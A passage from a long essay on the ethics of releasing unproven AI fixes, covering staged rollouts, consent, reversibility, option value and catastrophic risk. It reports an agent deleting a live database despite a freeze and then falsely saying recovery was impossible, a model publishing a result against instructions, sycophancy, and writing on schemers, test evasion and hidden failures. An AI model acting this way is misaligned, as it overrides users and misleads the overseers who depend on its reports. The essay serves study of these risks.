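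Restricting service first does not prove that the fix will work. The Albanian news site Albeu reports in *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) that California barred Waymo from its freeways in November after cars entered sections closed for roadworks. If that is correct, the freeway fix fell short too, although the restriction still spared passengers and road workers that risk for five weeks.

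### A substitute for individual consent

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to assess its risks and benefits. He treats its introduction as an experiment on society. Requiring consent from everyone affected would not suit such an experiment, because one person's refusal would block it for everybody. He instead proposes judging it by 16 conditions, derived from the principles that govern medical research: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy, and justice.

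The first condition is that there is no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, which is close to the necessity condition. Several others describe a careful staged release, in which the experimenters monitor what happens, contain the risks, scale up deliberately and are able and willing to stop. Four conditions take the place of individual consent: the people exposed should know about the experiment, be able to influence how it runs and be able to withdraw from it, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. Van de Poel also wants experimenters to exclude vulnerable people, give them extra protection or make sure they particularly benefit.

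Waymo did reasonably well on the technical conditions. Its own monitoring found the first case it traces to the fault, it installed the fix in steps, and it reported to a regulator. It did much worse on the conditions that replace consent. It gave the district an assurance when the district needed a warning that the fix was still unproven. Texas has allowed driverless cars since 2017, which is democratic approval of a kind, but no legislature considered whether Austin's children should bear the risk of testing this particular fix. The children, who are among the most vulnerable road users, could not withdraw. The body that spoke for them asked at least three times for a suspension during school travel hours and did not get one.

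The condition requires influence, which can mean less than a veto. Waymo could have met it to a fair extent by giving the district its encounter figures, agreeing on how many further violations would trigger a suspension, and letting an outsider count them. These steps would not have given a school board a veto over a technology that, as a defender of Waymo could argue, saves lives across the whole city.

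### Keeping some people on the faulty version

Keeping a holdout group on the old version gives a developer better evidence about a fix, but it creates its own consent problem, because the developer knowingly leaves those people with a fault it thinks it can remove.

Medicine has the same problem, because half the patients in a trial usually get what turns out to be the worse treatment. The standard defence is *equipoise*, the idea that a trial is fair as long as nobody knows which treatment is better. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman pointed out that this defence fails if it requires each doctor to be undecided. Most doctors have a hunch, and even an undecided doctor would start to favour one treatment after the first few results, which would end the trial. He proposed *clinical equipoise* instead, which exists when the expert community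 honestly disagrees about which treatment is better. A doctor with a preference can still enrol patients, because equally competent colleagues prefer the alternative. The trial must be able to settle the disagreement, and it is no longer justified once the evidence would persuade the experts.

A developer who believes in a fix can use the same reasoning if informed outsiders have real doubts about it. Outsiders often should have doubts, because software changes introduce new faults, as Waymo's August update did. Under clinical equipoise, the developer should end the holdout once the results would convince a sceptical outsider, even if a longer comparison would give a more precise estimate.

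It does not justify leaving people without a protection that everyone agrees is better. If the coding assistant can hold every deletion until the user confirms it, both groups should have that safeguard, and the developer can compare how often each version tries to delete something it shouldn't. Waymo also could not have defended keeping a random tenth of its cars on the August software for a semester after its engineers found the fault. But the staged installation left some cars on the old software for up to 12 days anyway, and comparing them with the updated cars would have added no risk. NHTSA has asked Waymo which software version the car was running in each incident. Five violations in Austin are too few for such a comparison, but the whole fleet's encounters with buses might be enough.

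The medical defence depends on patients' consent as well as on equipoise. Companies that run comparisons without asking for consent often anger the public, and some conclude that it is safer to give everybody the change at once. Meyer, Heck and colleagues studied this reaction in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), with 16 studies and 5,873 participants. In a typical study, some participants read about a hospital director who has safety precautions printed on doctors' badges, some about a director who puts them on posters, and others about one who randomly assigns patients to one or the other to see which saves more lives. Each group rated how appropriate the decision was. Participants often rated the experiment as inappropriate even when others found both the badges and the posters acceptable. The pattern appeared across nine topics,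 including the design of self-driving cars, and was as strong among people with more education and among professionals in the field.

The researchers argue that imposing an untested policy on everyone is also an experiment, but people learn less from it. That seems right for AI fixes. A developer who sends an unproven change to all users exposes more people to a possible new fault than one who withholds it from half of them, and may not be able to tell afterwards whether the change helped.

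The study applies less fully to a holdout group, though, because its participants mostly compared two acceptable options, and a version with a known fault isn't acceptable. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, in *Critical Condition* (2020), found that people dislike a company's experiment no more than they dislike the worst policy in it. If so, objections to a holdout would mainly be objections to the faulty version. A developer can address many of them by keeping the comparison short, adding whatever safeguards it has to both versions, and letting anyone who asks switch. Switching makes the comparison less reliable, but allowing it is probably worthwhile when the fault is serious. None of this helps bystanders, who can't choose which version drives past them.

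### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has some of the most detailed rules on testing AI on the public. Article 60 covers real-world tests of systems the Act lists as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The company must get a national authority to approve its test plan, though in some countries silence for 30 days counts as approval. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. The company must give extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason.

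Consent under Article 61 requires the company to tell people, before they take part, the purpose and length of the test, any inconvenience it may cause them, their right to refuse or leave, and how to ask the company to reverse a decision. The company must date and document their consent and give them a copy. Some police uses are exempt where asking for consent would defeat the test.

These rules mostly do not cover fixes to a product already on sale. Article 60 applies to tests before a company puts a system on the market or into service. A proposal that the European Commission made in November 2025 would extend it to AI in products such as medical devices, but also only before release. If a fix is a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the company did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose, the company has to assess the system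 again, and it could arguably use Article 60 to test the new version first. Most fixes are smaller, and for those the maker of a high-risk system has to monitor it in use, correct faults and report serious incidents, but these duties do not require it to tell people that a correction is unproven.

Many of these systems fall outside Article 60. A general coding assistant is not on the high-risk list, and driverless cars come under separate vehicle-approval laws. Bystanders probably fall outside Article 61 as well, because the Act defines the subject of a test as someone who *participates* in it, which does not obviously describe a pedestrian. Even the people whom the two articles protect best lose that protection at launch. A company that tries a hiring tool on 200 applicants before release needs documented consent from each of them. After release, it can make a modest change and learn from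 two million applicants whether the change worked, without asking any of them for consent.

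## Which harms can be undone

It is easier to justify exposing people to an unproven fix if the developer can put right whatever goes wrong. But someone who calls a release "reversible" could mean any of four things:

- *Rollback*: the developer can return users to an earlier version of the system.
- *Restoration*: someone can return what the failure damaged to about its former state.
- *Compensation*: the developer can make up for the damage, usually with money.
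- *An open option*: whatever the release does, people can still choose differently later.

Rolling back an AI system doesn't necessarily undo the harm it caused. A developer can roll back a coding assistant in minutes, but the files it deleted may still be lost for good. A user who has a backup can restore the files even if the developer never rolls the assistant back. Here, a *reversible harm* is one where what was lost can be restored without an unbearable burden, because restoration matters most to the person harmed.

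In a sense no harm meets this definition. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible because time runs only one way, so someone who spends an afternoon recovering files never gets the afternoon back. He suggests treating reversibility as a matter of degree and asking what it would cost to undo the harm. He also notes that irreversibility alone is no reason for special caution. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is permanent but hardly matters.

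### What a rollback leaves behind

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the damage and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

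The GPT‑4o rollback went fairly well, since users had the old version back about four days after the update was fully released. But it changed only what the model told people from then on. If someone had quit a job or broken with a relative because the model encouraged it, restoring the old version could not undo that. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, but OpenAI did not estimate how many acted on such advice. An estimate would be hard to make, because few people would trace a bad decision to a software update.

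OpenAI later published some deployment evidence on a related problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5, a later model, that was meant to improve its replies to people in distress. The company estimated how much less often the model's replies fell short of its standards in real use, compared with the version from that August. It also ran both versions through deliberately difficult tests, and the drop in the failure rate there follows from the scores it published:

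| Type of conversation | Drop in failures in real use | Drop in failures in tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | about 80% | 94% |

The fix seems to have worked, though for two of the three types it helped less in real use than the tests suggested. The figures are rough because such conversations are so rare that small changes in how OpenAI counts them can shift the results a lot, and because the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

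Even if the figures are exactly right, the update did not help anyone who had already received a bad reply. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With April's 500 million users, that would be 750,000 people a week. Most of them presumably get acceptable replies, but if a bad reply contributes to a death, a later version cannot undo that death.

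When a harm can't be undone, only compensation is left. OpenAI says a court has combined several mental-health lawsuits involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. Money can pay for treatment or replace lost earnings, but the person harmed first has to show that the model caused the harm, which is difficult when the cause is a series of conversations. Some losses also have no equivalent in money. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, if the available remedy isn't enough, or if outsiders can never know whether it is enough. A developer that plans to compensate for harm is therefore relying on victims who can be identified, can prove their case and have lost something that money can replace.

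### Images and results that others can copy

Harm is especially hard to undo once a failure puts something into circulation. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of women, and some of children, without their consent. In January 2026, after an international outcry, Musk's social network X announced restrictions, including blocking such images in Grok's public posts.

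Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that nine journalists then tested whether the curbs worked. They gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked it to put the people in sexual or humiliating poses, often adding that the subject had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 near the end of the month. In 31 of the 45 mid-January cases, the reporters had warned it that the subject was particularly vulnerable. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests.

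The fix worked on Grok's public account, where X had announced a block and the earlier flood of images had stopped, but it largely failed in the chatbot itself. The fall from 82% to 67% between the two rounds is weak evidence of further improvement, because a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed. xAI did not answer questions about whether it had altered anything.

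The reporters learned this using only pictures of one another. xAI could have run the same test on willing employees before X announced the curbs, so under the necessity condition it had little excuse for leaving the public to find out whether the curbs worked.

Even a perfect fix would have come too late for the people in the earlier images. X can delete a post, but not the copies that others have saved or sent on. The people shown were often bystanders. They would have to find every copy to restore their former situation, and they might have to find out who asked for the image before they could get compensation.

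OpenAI's long-running model published a benchmark result against instructions. OpenAI closed the post, but it lists six later record-setting entries that cite it. One came from a rival company's model, Claude Opus 4.7, which found the post during another firm's evaluation, used the method and gave credit. The leak did almost no harm and probably helped the contest. Closing the post would have been just as ineffective if the model had posted a customer's medical records or a working method of attack.

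### A database that was not lost

People can also mistake a reversible harm for an irreversible one. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although he had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that restoring an earlier state of the database would not work. He tried anyway and recovered the data.

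The Stack found that Replit had stated in its introductory documentation that its restore feature covered database changes. Lemkin could have undone the damage all along, and his main obstacle was a false statement, from the agent that had caused it, that the data was gone for good. Someone who believed the agent might have spent weeks rebuilding the records by hand, or given up. Lemkin told Fortune that he now knew to challenge such statements. Developers shouldn't count on every user to do the same, so software that checks the backups, rather than the agent, should tell users when data can't be recovered.

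A stored copy of his data helped Lemkin, whereas returning Replit's agent to an earlier version would not have restored his records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced improvements to the restore system, automatic separation of development and live databases, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The separation and the planning mode make such deletions less likely, and the better restore system makes them easier to undo. A developer can build in some reversibility before it releases a fix. Keeping files for 30 days after the coding assistant deletes them would make most unauthorised deletions nuisances rather than permanent losses.

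### The value of waiting

When a developer can't make a harm reversible, it may do better to postpone the release until it knows more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gives the classic account of why, using the example of whether to log a redwood forest or preserve it when nobody yet knows what the forest is worth. Because logging can't be undone, preserving the forest has extra value, since people can still decide to log it after they learn more. Economists call this extra value *option value*, or quasi-option value.

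Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result while studying whether to build a ring road through public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Suppose a developer thinks that a fix has a probability of 0.8 of working. A working fix is worth 10 units of benefit over its lifetime, of which 2 come in the first month. If the fix fails after full release, the failure costs 5 units when users can restore what they lost and 30 when they can't. Releasing the fix to everyone now is worth

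- 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 if the harm is irreversible
- 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 if it is reversible

Suppose that a month of testing would show for certain whether the fix works, without exposing anyone. The developer would then release only a working fix and lose only the first month's benefit, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 whether or not the harm is reversible. Releasing at once is worth 2 if the harm is irreversible and 7 if it is reversible, so the developer should wait only in the irreversible case.

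In the irreversible case, a developer that looked only at averages would release, because releasing is worth 2 on average, which is better than never releasing. This is the mistake Henry described. OECD's *Quasi-option value* measures the value of the option as the value of waiting minus the value of the best choice available without waiting, which here is 6.4 − 2 = 4.4.

This calculation gives no absolute rule against irreversible harm. With the other figures unchanged, waiting beats immediate release whenever the loss from a failure would exceed 8 units, whether or not anyone calls the harm irreversible. This fits Sunstein's view that reversibility is a matter of cost. Even when the loss would be 30 units, a developer more than about 94% sure of its fix should release it at once. Arrow and Fisher likewise saw irreversibility as something that reduces the benefits of an action, which people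 should then weigh against its costs in the usual way.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Sunstein makes this point about climate policy, where both emitting and spending money to cut emissions are hard to reverse. If a fix improves replies to suicidal users, a month's delay leaves some of them with the worse replies. In the example, avoiding this harm is part of the first month's benefit. In the irreversible case, waiting is better than full release as long as the first month accounts for less than 7.5 of the 10 units. A security fix might reach that threshold when attackers are already exploiting the fault, since most of the damage could happen in the first few weeks.

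### When only release teaches

The case for waiting to deploy an AI fix depends on the developer learning something in the meantime. For some questions, such as whether users read a warning before clicking "yes", the developer may learn nothing more until people use the new version. If so, waiting a month loses the first month's benefit and leaves the developer just as uncertain.

A small trial does much better. Suppose the developer gives the fix to 1% of users for a month and learns for certain whether it works. If it works, the developer gets 1% of the first month's benefit and all of the later benefit, or 8.02 units. If it fails, the harm is 1% of what a full release would have done, or 0.3 units in the irreversible case. The trial has an expected value of 0.8 × 8.02 − 0.2 × 0.3, or about 6.36 units.

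| Choice | Worth if failure is irreversible | Worth if failure is reversible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release to everyone now | 2 | 7 |
| Wait a month for a decisive test | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Wait a month without learning anything, then release | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| Give the fix to 1% of users for a month, then decide | 6.36 | 6.41 |

When a developer can learn whether a fix works only by releasing it, the possibility of irreversible harm is a reason to run a small trial rather than delay, because the trial is worth almost as much as a decisive test that exposes nobody. Each additional 1% of users makes the trial worth slightly less, so the developer should keep it as small as it can while still learning what it needs to. This assumes that exposing fewer users reduces the harm, which isn't true when a single use can do all the damage.

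Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, had already distinguished these two ways of learning. In their offshore oil example, a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a site holds enough oil to be worth extracting, so some development is necessary. But researchers can usually study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without felling the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought the second situation was often more relevant to environmental decisions, and they stressed that whether development is needed, and how much, are questions of fact. An AI developer that says only deployment can answer its question should likewise have to show that this is true and how much deployment it needs.

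How much a developer can learn from a 1% trial depends on the amount of traffic. With the coding assistant's heavy traffic, a 1% trial of a fix that did nothing would cause about three deletions an hour, and the developer would probably know within a day. But 1% of 300 trusted users is three people, and a month of their sessions would provide almost no evidence about a rare failure.

The model in Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) is much less favourable to small trials. It assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of people who have adopted the technology, so a trial on 1% of users has only a 1% chance of exposing a bad fix. In the irreversible case above, the 1% trial would then be worth only about 0.5, because the developer would almost always go on to release a bad fix to everyone. The best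 trial would cover about 63% of users and be worth about 2.8. Gans was modelling the spread of AI through society, where some harms may appear only once many people use it. His assumption is probably too pessimistic for a fault that shows up in individual uses, but it may suit one that appears only when many agents interact.

Gans also finds that when adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn from use should lead an optimist, who would otherwise adopt the technology fully, to hold back somewhat. It may also give a pessimist, who would otherwise reject the technology, reason to adopt a little. The example shows the pessimist's case if the probability that the fix works is 0.7 instead of 0.8. Releasing the fix to everyone is then worth −2, so a developer that could not learn from a trial would abandon it, but a decisive 1% trial is worth about 5.5. In his article *The Right Way to Regulate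 AI* (2024), Gans therefore recommends running small experiments while people can still limit the damage, rather than pausing AI development.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) support more gradual adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, but they assume that society learns about the risks as time passes. Gans attributes much of the disagreement to this assumption, since people who can learn by waiting have less reason to learn by adopting. The assumptions that people learn by waiting and that they learn by adopting can both be right about different faults in the same AI system, because developers can answer some questions from old conversations but need a trial to answer others.

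A trial also has to measure the right thing. Before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI tried it on a small share of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. The results were good, as one might expect, because these measures can favor a model that is too eager to please. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. A larger trial with the same measures would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it will let concerns like its testers' block a release even when the metrics look good.

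Gans also points out that reducing harm and learning about it can substitute for each other. If the coding assistant's developer stores deleted files and so cuts the harm of a failure from 30 units to 5, its best choice is to release the fix to everyone without a trial first. How much the developer gains by storing the files depends on what it would have done otherwise. It gains 5 units if it would have released the fix to everyone untested, but only about 0.6 if it would have run the 1% trial.

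### Small harms that add up

These calculations treat each fix separately, but people live with the effects of many fixes and many conversations. A harm that is easy to reverse when it happens once may become lasting if it recurs faster than people can repair it.

Suppose a coding assistant leaves 100 new security holes a month in its users' programs, and the users repair a tenth of the open holes each month. Each hole is easy to close, but the number open climbs towards 1,000. If a fix then cuts new holes by 80%, the total falls towards 200, but a year later about 430 are still open. A developer that counted only new holes would call the fix a success within a month, though its users would remain exposed for much longer. Sunstein, citing the judge Richard Posner, describes the same pattern in the atmosphere. Because greenhouse gases persist, their concentration can keep rising even when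 yearly emissions hold steady or decline.

Staged releases can have this problem too. The developer in the earlier example was willing to accept 20 deletions while it tested one fix. If it tested a fix every week on the same terms, it could cause more than 1,000 deletions a year without exceeding its limit, and heavy users might suffer several. A yearly limit across all fixes would prevent this, as would a rule that anyone harmed in one trial is left out of the next. Changes can also combine in ways that separate checks miss. In its early assessment of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have made the model sycophantic.

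Some harms to people build up across conversations that look harmless one at a time. OpenAI describes emotional reliance as a pattern in which someone may become attached to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, and it saw possible signs of heightened attachment in about 0.15% of weekly users. A person can stop using ChatGPT at any time, but friendships neglected for a year may not recover. In 2026, OpenAI called recognising risks that become clear only over time a difficult, long-term challenge, and its work on the problem at that point covered only self-harm and harm to others.

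OpenAI's policy for its most serious risks is a poor fit for slow harms. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company prioritises a risk when it is plausible, measurable, severe, new and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion is sensible, since a developer needs to prepare in advance for harm that leaves no time to react or that nobody can repair. But a slow harm is not instantaneous, and it may look remediable until it is too late to repair. The same update removed the risk of AI persuading people on a large scale from the framework, and OpenAI now handles it through rules on use and investigations of misuse.

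OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also sets a high threshold for severity. A footnote defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A single death is irreversible but falls far below that threshold. OpenAI says its other safeguards cover lesser harms, and it would be unreasonable to expect one policy to cover everything. But a fix that passes the framework's review could still harm individuals irreversibly.

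Slow harms can also remove the option to change course. Gans warns that by the time a technology's harms emerge, it may have advanced so far that switching to a safer alternative is difficult or impossible. Something similar can happen to a company that hands its bookkeeping to an AI agent. In the first month, it can easily go back to its old methods. After three years, going back may be hard even if each update was reversible when it was released, because the staff who knew those methods may have left and the developer may have retired the version of the agent that the company trusted.

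A month-long trial would miss most of this. To detect it, a developer could ask volunteers to stay on an older version for a year and compare them with similar users who received every update. It could measure, for example, how much each group relies on the system and how easily they can manage without it. Because the results would take a long time, the developer would also have to keep the older version running, and help users keep their own records and skills, for as long as it might need to reverse the updates.

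## When a single failure could be a catastrophe

Small trials, backups and quick rollbacks are useful because people can recover from a failure and apply what they learned from it. A *catastrophic failure* is so large or lasting that those affected can do neither. Very few fixes carry that risk, and a failed attempt to stop a coding assistant from deleting files doesn't. But if a developer has retrained a very capable model to stop it from breaking into power stations or helping people make biological weapons, releasing the model and counting failures is a much less attractive way to find out whether the retraining worked.

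People who object to learning this way often say that there is only one try. They may mean any of three things:

- New control software for a chemical plant might release poison over a town. An accident would show engineers what was wrong, and they could correct it at every other plant, but hardly anyone would run the software just to find out. The trial is *impermissible*.
- A model that manages small accounts honestly might steal from a large one. The owner could survive the theft and learn from it, but the honest years were poor evidence of what the model would do. The trial with small accounts was *uninformative*.
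- A model might cause human extinction. The failure would show beyond doubt that the fix hadn't worked, but nobody would be left to make a better one. The lesson is *unusable*.

### Whether a lesson could be worth the loss

The argument for calling a trial impermissible is that the release has a real chance of causing a catastrophe and that nothing the developer could learn would justify such a loss. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a similar standard, under which any catastrophic failure rate above zero is presumed unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise.

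Taken literally, the second premise would forbid almost everything. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that someone who sips from a bottle of water is betting their life that it isn't poisoned. Nobody worries about this, because the water is almost certainly fine. The argument therefore depends on how likely the catastrophe is. If the evidence from a trial is worth 10 units and a catastrophe would do 10 million units of harm, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss only if the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million. Even then, many people would object to a company making that calculation for them, because a large enough catastrophe would affect nearly everyone, including people who had no part in the trial.

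Fixes raise a further objection, because people may already be using the faulty version. If that version could cause a catastrophe, an unproven fix may well reduce the danger. This is a good reason to prefer the fix to the old version, but the developer can usually switch the system off instead. The objection is much stronger when the developer can't, for example because other people have their own copies of the model and will keep running them with or without the fix.

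### The trials that would prove the risk is low

A developer can't use real-world deployment to establish that the risk of catastrophe is tiny. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 per trial, it would need 30,000 trials without a catastrophe, by the rule of three. If the risk were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe in those trials would be 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

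Choosing a different target doesn't help. Showing that the risk is below 1 in a million takes 3 million trials, and if the risk is actually 1 in a million, those trials also have a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe. A clean record is convincing only because a system with that much risk would probably have failed by then.

The trials are less dangerous if the true risk is well below the target:

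| True risk per trial | Chance of a catastrophe in 30,000 trials |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3% |
| 1 in 3 million | 1% |

To keep the chance of catastrophe during the trials to 1%, the developer would need to know in advance that the risk is about 1 in 3 million. That is about 300 times lower than the figure it hopes to establish, so a developer that already knew this wouldn't need the trials.

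A smaller trial doesn't solve the problem either, because it reduces the evidence in the same proportion as the opportunities for a catastrophe.

For a widely used system, even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is far too high. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the general point that very rare failures add up over millions of uses. At a million relevant uses an hour, a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe per use means one catastrophe every six weeks on average.

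Aviation has partly escaped this circle. Its engineers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but as *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* notes, that figure is a target for the safety argument, not a measured rate. Because of the circularity, failure-free use alone can't prove a system safe, but engineers can also use other kinds of evidence, such as testing parts separately and reasoning about how those parts fail together. This is harder for AI developers, who understand the inside of a model much less well than engineers understand an aircraft.

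### Whether good behaviour in safe conditions counts

The argument that a trial is uninformative depends on the premises that a system behaves differently when it has the chance to do something catastrophic, and that no safe trial can convincingly reproduce that chance.

A system can behave this way without human-like cunning. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Rick Korzekwa (2023) describes an experiment in which the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria paused the simulation, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates later rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop replicating when they received them.

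Real use largely solves this problem for ordinary failures, but may not for catastrophic ones. A model may answer a million genuine questions without ever having a chance to do anything catastrophic, so its good behaviour is evidence only about situations where it has no such chance. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. The borrower may be equally intelligent and have the same character both times, but can still work out when stealing is worthwhile.

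The way developers choose fixes may make matters worse. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research notes that companies favour training methods that improve behaviour in real use. That selects for models that still exploit flaws in their training but don't show the resulting bad habits to customers. One such model would be a *schemer*, which behaves well for now to gain power later. If a fix turned an openly misbehaving model into a schemer, its deployment record would improve. Greenblatt adds that this selection would also favour other kinds of model, and he doesn't think the sloppy, overselling behaviour of current models is deliberate sabotage.

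In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth describes a version of the problem that involves no scheming, in which a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They fix some errors but also make the software fail silently, so customers suffer faults that the executive no longer sees. Wentworth thinks training on human approval can have the same effect. In one experiment, a simulated robot that people were training to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to succeed.

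Sometimes people miss a danger because they don't know what to look for, even though nobody is hiding it. Wentworth imagines a model that designs a cheap fusion generator for home use. The generator works as promised, but someone discovers after the plans have spread that it is easy to turn into a bomb. A thousand successful generators would not have revealed this danger, because nobody had asked whether one could be turned into a bomb.

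One commenter objected that Wentworth treats learning from failures as something that either works or doesn't. A training method can remove some problems and hide others, and the question is whether enough of them are found. Wentworth replied that companies will fix the noticeable problems anyway, so safety researchers should concentrate on the rest. That may be good advice for researchers, but it doesn't answer the objection for developers, who still need to know how many problems their methods have missed.

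There are other reasons to think safe trials provide some evidence. Some catastrophes would be accidents, and a faulty controller that can't distinguish a test from a live plant can't choose to fail only in the live plant. Even a scheming AI would have to conceal its aims across an enormous number of conversations. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that the misaligned models researchers had found so far were easy to detect because they wrote down their bad reasoning, misbehaved openly and treated invented scenarios as real.

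Hubinger, however, considers these the easy cases and expects more capable models to hide their aims better. He has some hope for reading a model's internal activity, because a more capable model may be better at acting well during a test without being better at not thinking about it. If so, developers could get evidence without giving the model a real opportunity to misbehave. But first they would have to show that their tools can detect a hidden aim in a model as capable as the one they want to release.

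### Whether anyone can use the lesson

A lesson is unusable if the failure destroys the people or controls needed for a second attempt. Yudkowsky gives the example of a fix to the Viking 1 lander on Mars. In November 1982, ground engineers sent the lander a software update intended to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. The engineers had sensibly designed the lander to accept updates, but this one left them unable to send a correction.

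An AI developer could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If a change to a coding assistant also disables its monitor, the developer might not be able to tell that anything has gone wrong. The obvious precaution is to keep monitoring and rollback on separate systems that neither the model nor the fix can alter, and to test changes to those systems more strictly than any others.

The Viking 1 team could do nothing more for their spacecraft, but NASA could apply the lesson to later ones. Most disasters likewise leave someone able to learn from them. If a failure bankrupts one hospital, other hospitals can still learn from it, though that doesn't make the trial any more acceptable to the first. The argument applies fully only when a failure leaves nobody able to respond, as with extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI.

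### Why retraining works when the stakes are low

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes situations where this worry disappears. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about the system's average behaviour over a long period. When users bring new kinds of task, the model may do badly for a while, but the developer retrains it on what happened and it adapts. Each error does little harm, so the whole adjustment period does little harm too.

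More formally, suppose the model makes *T* decisions. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can matter, and let *k* be the delay before the developer can retrain on a decision's results, counted in decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that always behaves as its developers intend, within a constant multiple of

ρ × *k* × √*T*

Suppose a decision can do at most $1 of harm and the developer can retrain after every 100 decisions. Leaving out the constant, the limit after 10,000 decisions is $10,000, or $1 per decision. After 100 million decisions it is $1 million, or one cent per decision, so errors continue but the average harm per decision becomes trivial.

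This argument works only if ρ × *k*, the most damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If one decision can destroy everything, that limit is larger than the total possible loss and is no reassurance. Christiano also assumes that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or seize control from people, since either would prevent the correction the argument depends on.

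The argument also assumes that the developer can judge which decisions were good, so it doesn't cover errors that nobody recognises. Mathematicians can prove the limit only for a simple class of learning problems that doesn't include neural networks, the technology behind current AI models. Christiano expects a similar limit to hold for neural networks but offers no proof.

Low stakes don't make a system safe, either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people couldn't understand what the AI systems were doing, things could still go badly wrong through a series of steps that each looked harmless.

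### Learning when one error is fatal

A simple learning method shows what is lost when errors become fatal. Suppose an assistant must learn when it may delete a file, and its developer gives it 1,024 candidate rules, only one of which is correct. For each request, the assistant follows the majority of the remaining rules and then finds out whether it was right. If it was wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong too, and the assistant discards them. Ten errors would leave only the correct rule, so the assistant can make at most ten.

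This is the *halving algorithm*. The number of errors it makes is at most the logarithm of the number of candidates, a standard result that *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also uses. If the limit is ten errors and each costs $1,000, the assistant will cost its users at most $10,000, however many requests it handles. If one error is fatal, the limit is worthless, since the first error could come on the first request.

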